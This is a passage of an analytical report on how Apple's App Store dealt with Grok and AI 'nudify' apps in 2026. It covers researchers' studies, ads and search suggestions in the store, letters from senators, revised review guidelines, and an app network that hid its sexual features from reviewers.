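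When the researchers searched the App Store for "nudify", Grok was the first unpaid result, below an ad for another app. Grok was one of the most popular free apps that month, which may explain its position. Still, Apple's search was showing Grok to people looking for a nudify app while Apple was privately demanding changes to it, or very soon afterward.

Apple declined to comment to the researchers but told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers that they risked removal. The Tech Transparency Project counted 27 removals. The warnings are further evidence that xAI was not the only developer given a chance to fix its app before facing removal. Apple told CNBC about these warnings within days but never announced its warning to xAI. It is not known whether Apple had also warned the developers of the 28 apps it removed.

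### Ads and search suggestions in April

The group's second study appeared on 15 April, the day after NBC News revealed Apple's letter about Grok. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), the researchers' searches returned 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, of which roughly 40 percent could show women nude or scantily clad. Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026) puts the number of such apps at 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's. Those numbers are well below January's, but the second study relied on searches alone, so the drop doesn't show that the problem had shrunk.

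The more serious finding was that Apple's store promoted nudify apps. When the researchers typed part of a search term, the store suggested longer phrases that led to more of these apps. In three of their searches of the store, the top result was an ad for a nudify app. Apple controls all advertising in its store, so the researchers wrote, in a passage 404 Media quoted, that Apple "is selling and placing these ads". A reviewer can miss what an app does with an unusual request, but it is harder to excuse Apple for taking money to show a nudify app to someone who has just searched for one.

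Apple removed 15 apps after Bloomberg asked about the study. Android Authority pointed out that the stores had also removed apps after the January study and that new ones had appeared within months. On 17 April the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, called on Apple and Google to drop the ads and stop people from searching for nudify apps (NCOSE's *New Research Finds Apple App Store and Google Play Target Users* (2026)). By the time of the group's autumn study, Apple had done some of this by blocking searches for "nudify" and several similar terms.

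### Demands from officials

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, had written to Tim Cook on 1 April, two weeks before the April study. In the letter (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026), he argued that letting such apps use a company's services "makes tech companies complicit in these harms". He asked how many people Apple employed to find the apps, how it trained them, how many user complaints it had received in the past year, and how many of the apps it had found on its own. Apple's transparency report for 2025 does not count nudify apps separately, so he could not have found the answers there.

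Ossoff also asked about Apple's sign-on system, which lets people log in to outside services with their Apple account. Apple can stop a website from using this login, even though App Review has no power over websites. Ossoff asked for answers by 1 May to help him consider legislation. No reply from Apple is publicly known.

In May, UltraViolet Action and more than 50 other organizations wrote to state attorneys general, asking them to investigate the app stores and take legal action for enabling and profiting from deepfake abuse, according to Sherman, UltraViolet Action's campaign director. The women's rights group had organized January's letters to Apple and Google, which relied on Apple's own rules. Only Apple can enforce those rules, whereas an attorney general can demand documents and go to court.

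Gadget Review's *How Apple and Google Are Profiting From Non-Consensual AI Abuse Apps* reported that 54 organizations signed and the two stores carried 102 nudify apps. That total adds January's counts for each store, 47 and 55, so it counts the 38 apps in both stores twice.

In July, San Francisco demanded that Apple and Google delete nudify apps from their stores. AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines to Address Nonconsensual AI Deepfake Intimate* (2026) puts the number of apps at eight. Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reported on 18 July that Apple had removed several after "legal action". Sherman describes the city's demand as a cease-and-desist letter, which warns that a lawsuit may follow. Grok was presumably not one of the eight, since it stayed in the store.

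Apple removed apps after questions from CNBC in January and Bloomberg in April, and after a demand from San Francisco in July. It may also have removed many that nobody outside the company had noticed, but it has not published the figures Ossoff wanted, so the public knows only about the apps that outsiders found first.

### The new wording in Apple's guidelines

Apple made two relevant changes to its guidelines in 2026. In June it added a procedure for apps with bad user content. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, summarized it as a duty to remove content that breaks Apple's guidelines or the app's own standards, with escalating consequences. Depending on the developer's response, Apple may remove the app "until you can demonstrate improvements that bring your app into compliance" (quoted in MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for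 Low-Quality Apps*, 2026). Developers without a plan for dealing with violations also risk removal.

This is close to how Apple handled Grok, but the standard is higher. A removed app must improve enough to comply, whereas Apple had called Grok only "substantially improved". Under the new text, Apple still decides whether to remove an app.

The second change, on 16 October, was the first to mention sexual deepfakes. Apple published new guidelines with a short post explaining them. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found that the two do not quite match.

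In the post, Apple writes that pornographic material "has long been prohibited on the App Store" and that this ban covers apps that "generate nudity or sexually explicit imagery", including nudify apps. Apple also announces that rule 1.2, on user-generated content, now requires apps to "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual intimate imagery, including imagery made with AI.

Rule 1.2 itself is milder. It lists "nonconsensual intimate imagery" among the problems that apps with user content can have, next to copyright infringement and anonymous bullying. The four safeguards that follow, including a filter for objectionable material, are essentially unchanged. The closing paragraph requires developers to remove content that breaks the rule. Developers who lack proper safeguards or don't fix a violation after Apple notifies them "may be considered in violation of the Developer Code of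 Conduct". The ban on nudify apps is therefore clearest in Apple's post explaining the rules, since the rule mainly covers what developers must do about the images.

Apple also added rule 2.5.19 against "bait-and-switch" apps, which show reviewers one thing and do another after approval. Rechsteiner (2026) reported in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that Apple can remove such an app and expel its developer from the program that lets companies publish in the store. An older version of rule 2.3.1, quoted in *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, a post on Apple's developer site, already forbade hidden features and made "egregious or repeated behavior" grounds for expulsion.

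Under a third amendment, Apple will remove apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children, and will also block them from alternative distribution (channels outside its own store). The block adds to the earlier rules, because a developer might previously have hoped to move a banned app to another marketplace.

Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, was scathing about Apple's decision to strengthen its rules after admitting that they already banned these apps. He thinks that App Review can only punish bait-and-switch afterward, not prevent it. That seems right about rule 2.5.19, because a second rule will not deter a developer who was already willing to deceive reviewers. Clearer wording may still help an honest developer who had not realized that a photo editor needs a filter to stop it from undressing people.

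### Whether the new rules cover Grok

Rule 1.2 applies to Grok. It now covers apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share" content, and it lists "AI content creation apps" as one type. Grok's pictures therefore count as user-generated content, and Apple no longer has to rely on the word "creepy" to object to sexual deepfakes.

The rule is less clear about what Grok must do. It still doesn't specify how well the filter must work, so Apple could again settle for improvement. The passages that Rijo quotes also don't define "intimate". A nude picture is plainly intimate, but xAI could dispute whether a picture of a woman in a sports bra or a towel is, and NBC News found pictures of that sort in April. The filter is also meant to catch material before users post it, so the rule might not cover someone who makes a picture in the Grok app and keeps it. Apple could still use rule 4.7, which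 makes developers responsible for their chatbots.

Read literally, Apple's post applies the ban on pornography to any app that generates nudity, with no exception for imaginary people. Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, so if Apple enforced the rule as written, it would have to object to a feature that xAI offers openly. Apple has given no sign of doing so.

Rule 2.5.19 fits Grok badly because xAI did not disguise the app, and its ability to edit photos was widely known in January. The rule might apply if xAI tightened the model's filters for reviewers and deliberately loosened them after the app was approved. But an ordinary model update can also weaken a filter, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

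Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, wrote in a passage quoted by Tsai that he had kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He thinks this works only if reviewers tell developers what they have seen. He described how Apple closed the account of the developer of an app called AI Photo, alleging a pattern of misleading behavior in a letter that named no app, version or date. He also believes that since about the middle of 2026 App Review has been closing accounts on its own, a decision a separate fraud team used to make. This is only one side of the story, but if he is right, a small developer accused of deceit may learn less about its offense than xAI did, since Apple says xAI had "further engagement" before approval.

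### Accounts for a 13-year-old

Three days before Apple announced the October rules, the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on a third study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), which the group published on 19 October. The timing suggests that the request influenced when Apple made its announcement, but Apple had probably been working on the text for longer than three days.

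The researchers created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy in the United States, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. They used each account to search for 14 terms, some blunt and others as ordinary as "AI photo editor". They then tested the first 15 apps from each search, again using AI-made pictures of women. Apple blocked five of the 14 searches and Google blocked four.

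| Account | Apps that could sexualize a photo |
|---|---|
| Apple, default settings | 61 |
| Apple, parental controls | 24 |
| Google, default settings | 47 |
| Google, parental controls | 51 |

*Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the account-level figures. They add up to 183, but some apps appeared on more than one account, so there were 135 different apps. The group stressed that the boy could get dozens of apps "regardless of whether parental controls were enabled". That is true, but it understates the effect of Apple's controls, which cut the number by more than half, while Google's made no useful difference.

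Parental controls failed mainly because of age ratings. Both companies' stores calculate an app's rating from the developer's own answers about it. One of the apps was rated suitable for nine-year-olds, so a parent who allowed only apps rated for 13-year-olds would not have kept it off a child's phone. The researchers also found that some purchases inside the apps went through without a parent's approval. Apple told them that this should not have happened and that it was investigating.

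As in January, the count includes apps that can only add a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity. Apple objected to calling some of the photo editors nudify apps. That is a reasonable objection to the label but a weaker defense of the age rating, since few parents would expect an app rated for nine-year-olds to put a classmate in lingerie. The study also did not measure how many teenagers use the apps or what they do with them.

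The group said Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six by 28 September. Copies on the test phones kept working after the removals.

### $3.9 billion or $100 million

Public debate about nudify apps now includes revenue figures that differ by a factor of more than 30.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $117 million | Tech Transparency Project, January | Everything 64 apps in the two stores had ever earned |
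| $122 million | Campaign for Accountability, April | Everything the apps in the second study had ever earned |
| $3.9 billion | Tech Transparency Project, October | Worldwide revenue of the 135 apps in the third study |
| Over $100 million | Senator Wyden's office, November | Revenue of nudify apps marketed through ads on Meta's platforms, with no source named |

The first three are estimates from AppMagic, an app analytics company. They jumped between April and October because the researchers looked at different apps. The October searches included general terms for photo and video editing, which bring up some of the most popular apps in either store. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, an average of about 41 million each, compared with fewer than 13 million for the apps in the April study. Most people who pay for a popular photo editor are presumably not paying to undress anybody. The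 $3.9 billion is therefore the income of apps that can sexualize a photo, and nobody knows how much of it came from people using them to do so.

Sherman wrote on 3 December that Apple and Google "had made a combined revenue of $3.9 billion" from nudify apps "such as Grok". This mistakenly attributes the apps' revenue to the stores, which take a cut of up to 30 percent. If $3.9 billion is what users paid, the two companies' share was at most about $1.2 billion. Grok may only be Sherman's example of a nudify app. The Tech Transparency Project does not name it in its key findings, and Grok's income would in any case come largely from people who pay for a chatbot.

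The senators' figure most likely comes from the January or April study, since both totals are a little over $100 million. The senators' press release describes the apps as ones that advertise on Facebook and Instagram, but neither study was about such apps. The senators' figure is still the better guide to what the more blatant apps earn, because the earlier studies used narrower searches, though it includes some apps with innocent uses.

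### A network that hid from reviewers

In November, AI Forensics, the European group that had studied Grok's images in January, published a study that traced ads on Meta's platforms to the apps behind them. According to a letter to Meta from Senator Wyden's office (2026), the study found a network of 444 connected applications and more than 84,000 matching ads since 1 January.

The apps posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches. Bouchaud, who also did the group's first study of Grok, examined their code and found that each app contacted a server when someone installed it. The app sent details such as the user's language and how the user had reached the app, and the server sent back instructions to show either the innocent version or the sexual one. People who came through an ad could get the sexual version, while those who found the same app directly, as a reviewer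 might, saw the innocent one. WIRED, which investigated the network with the researchers, reported that the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, and that users could pay through Apple.

The network exploited the same limit of App Review that mattered in the Grok case, but its developers set out to deceive. Rule 2.5.19 covers exactly this conduct, as Apple's existing rule against hidden features already did. The study isn't a fair test of the new rule, which was only about two weeks old when WIRED published its report.

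It is unclear how many of the 444 were iPhone apps. The senators call them all applications, but *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of over 400 apps and websites across both stores. Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). Either most of the network was outside the App Store or Apple did not find all of it.

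WIRED found apparent links to KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong. Meta said it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025 and that the company had kept trying to return. After WIRED shared its list of web domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts but reported only about 3,000 related ads. The senators noticed that this was a small fraction of the 84,000 ads. Meta has not explained the difference, though it may have counted only ads that linked directly to those domains.

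### The November letters and Apple's reply

Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on 18 November. In January they had wanted two named apps removed from the store, but this time they asked about enforcement more broadly, including whether Apple and Google could "identify repeat offenders" and "disrupt coordinated networks", according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. They also cited a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child safety group, in which 6 percent of young people said they had been targeted with fake intimate images, and a UNICEF report from February that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year.

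The letter to Meta also bears on Apple. In September the Tech Transparency Project had identified 332 paid ads on Facebook and Instagram with apparent CSAM, 298 of which led to AI image and video apps available in Apple's or Google's store. Senator Wyden's office also asked what Meta had shared through Lantern, which technology companies use to warn one another about such services. If Meta knew which apps the ads were promoting and told Apple through Lantern, Apple could have acted before any journalist asked, but nobody outside the companies knows whether Meta shared that information.

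Apple replied the same day through The Guardian. According to MacDailyNews, it restated its ban and said it had removed 28 of the apps in the October study before it received the report, and had acted at once against others that broke its rules. The researchers' Apple accounts reached between 61 and 85 different apps, so 28 would be between a third and just under half. Apple added that the tests used older software without its latest parental controls and more detailed age ratings. Newer controls might well have blocked more of the apps for a 13-year-old, but that would not explain why the apps were in the store for adults.

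The senators want full answers by 9 December. Sherman points out that Democrats will soon have a majority in the Senate, which would let them hold hearings and demand documents. John Ternus succeeded Cook as Apple's chief executive during the year. UltraViolet Action has sent the attorneys general a second letter, from more than 12,000 people. None of the three states that have sued over Grok's images has sued Apple for distributing the app.

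Grok was still in the App Store on 3 December. Apple has not said publicly whether it has tested the app against the October rules, and there is no report that it has rejected another version since January.
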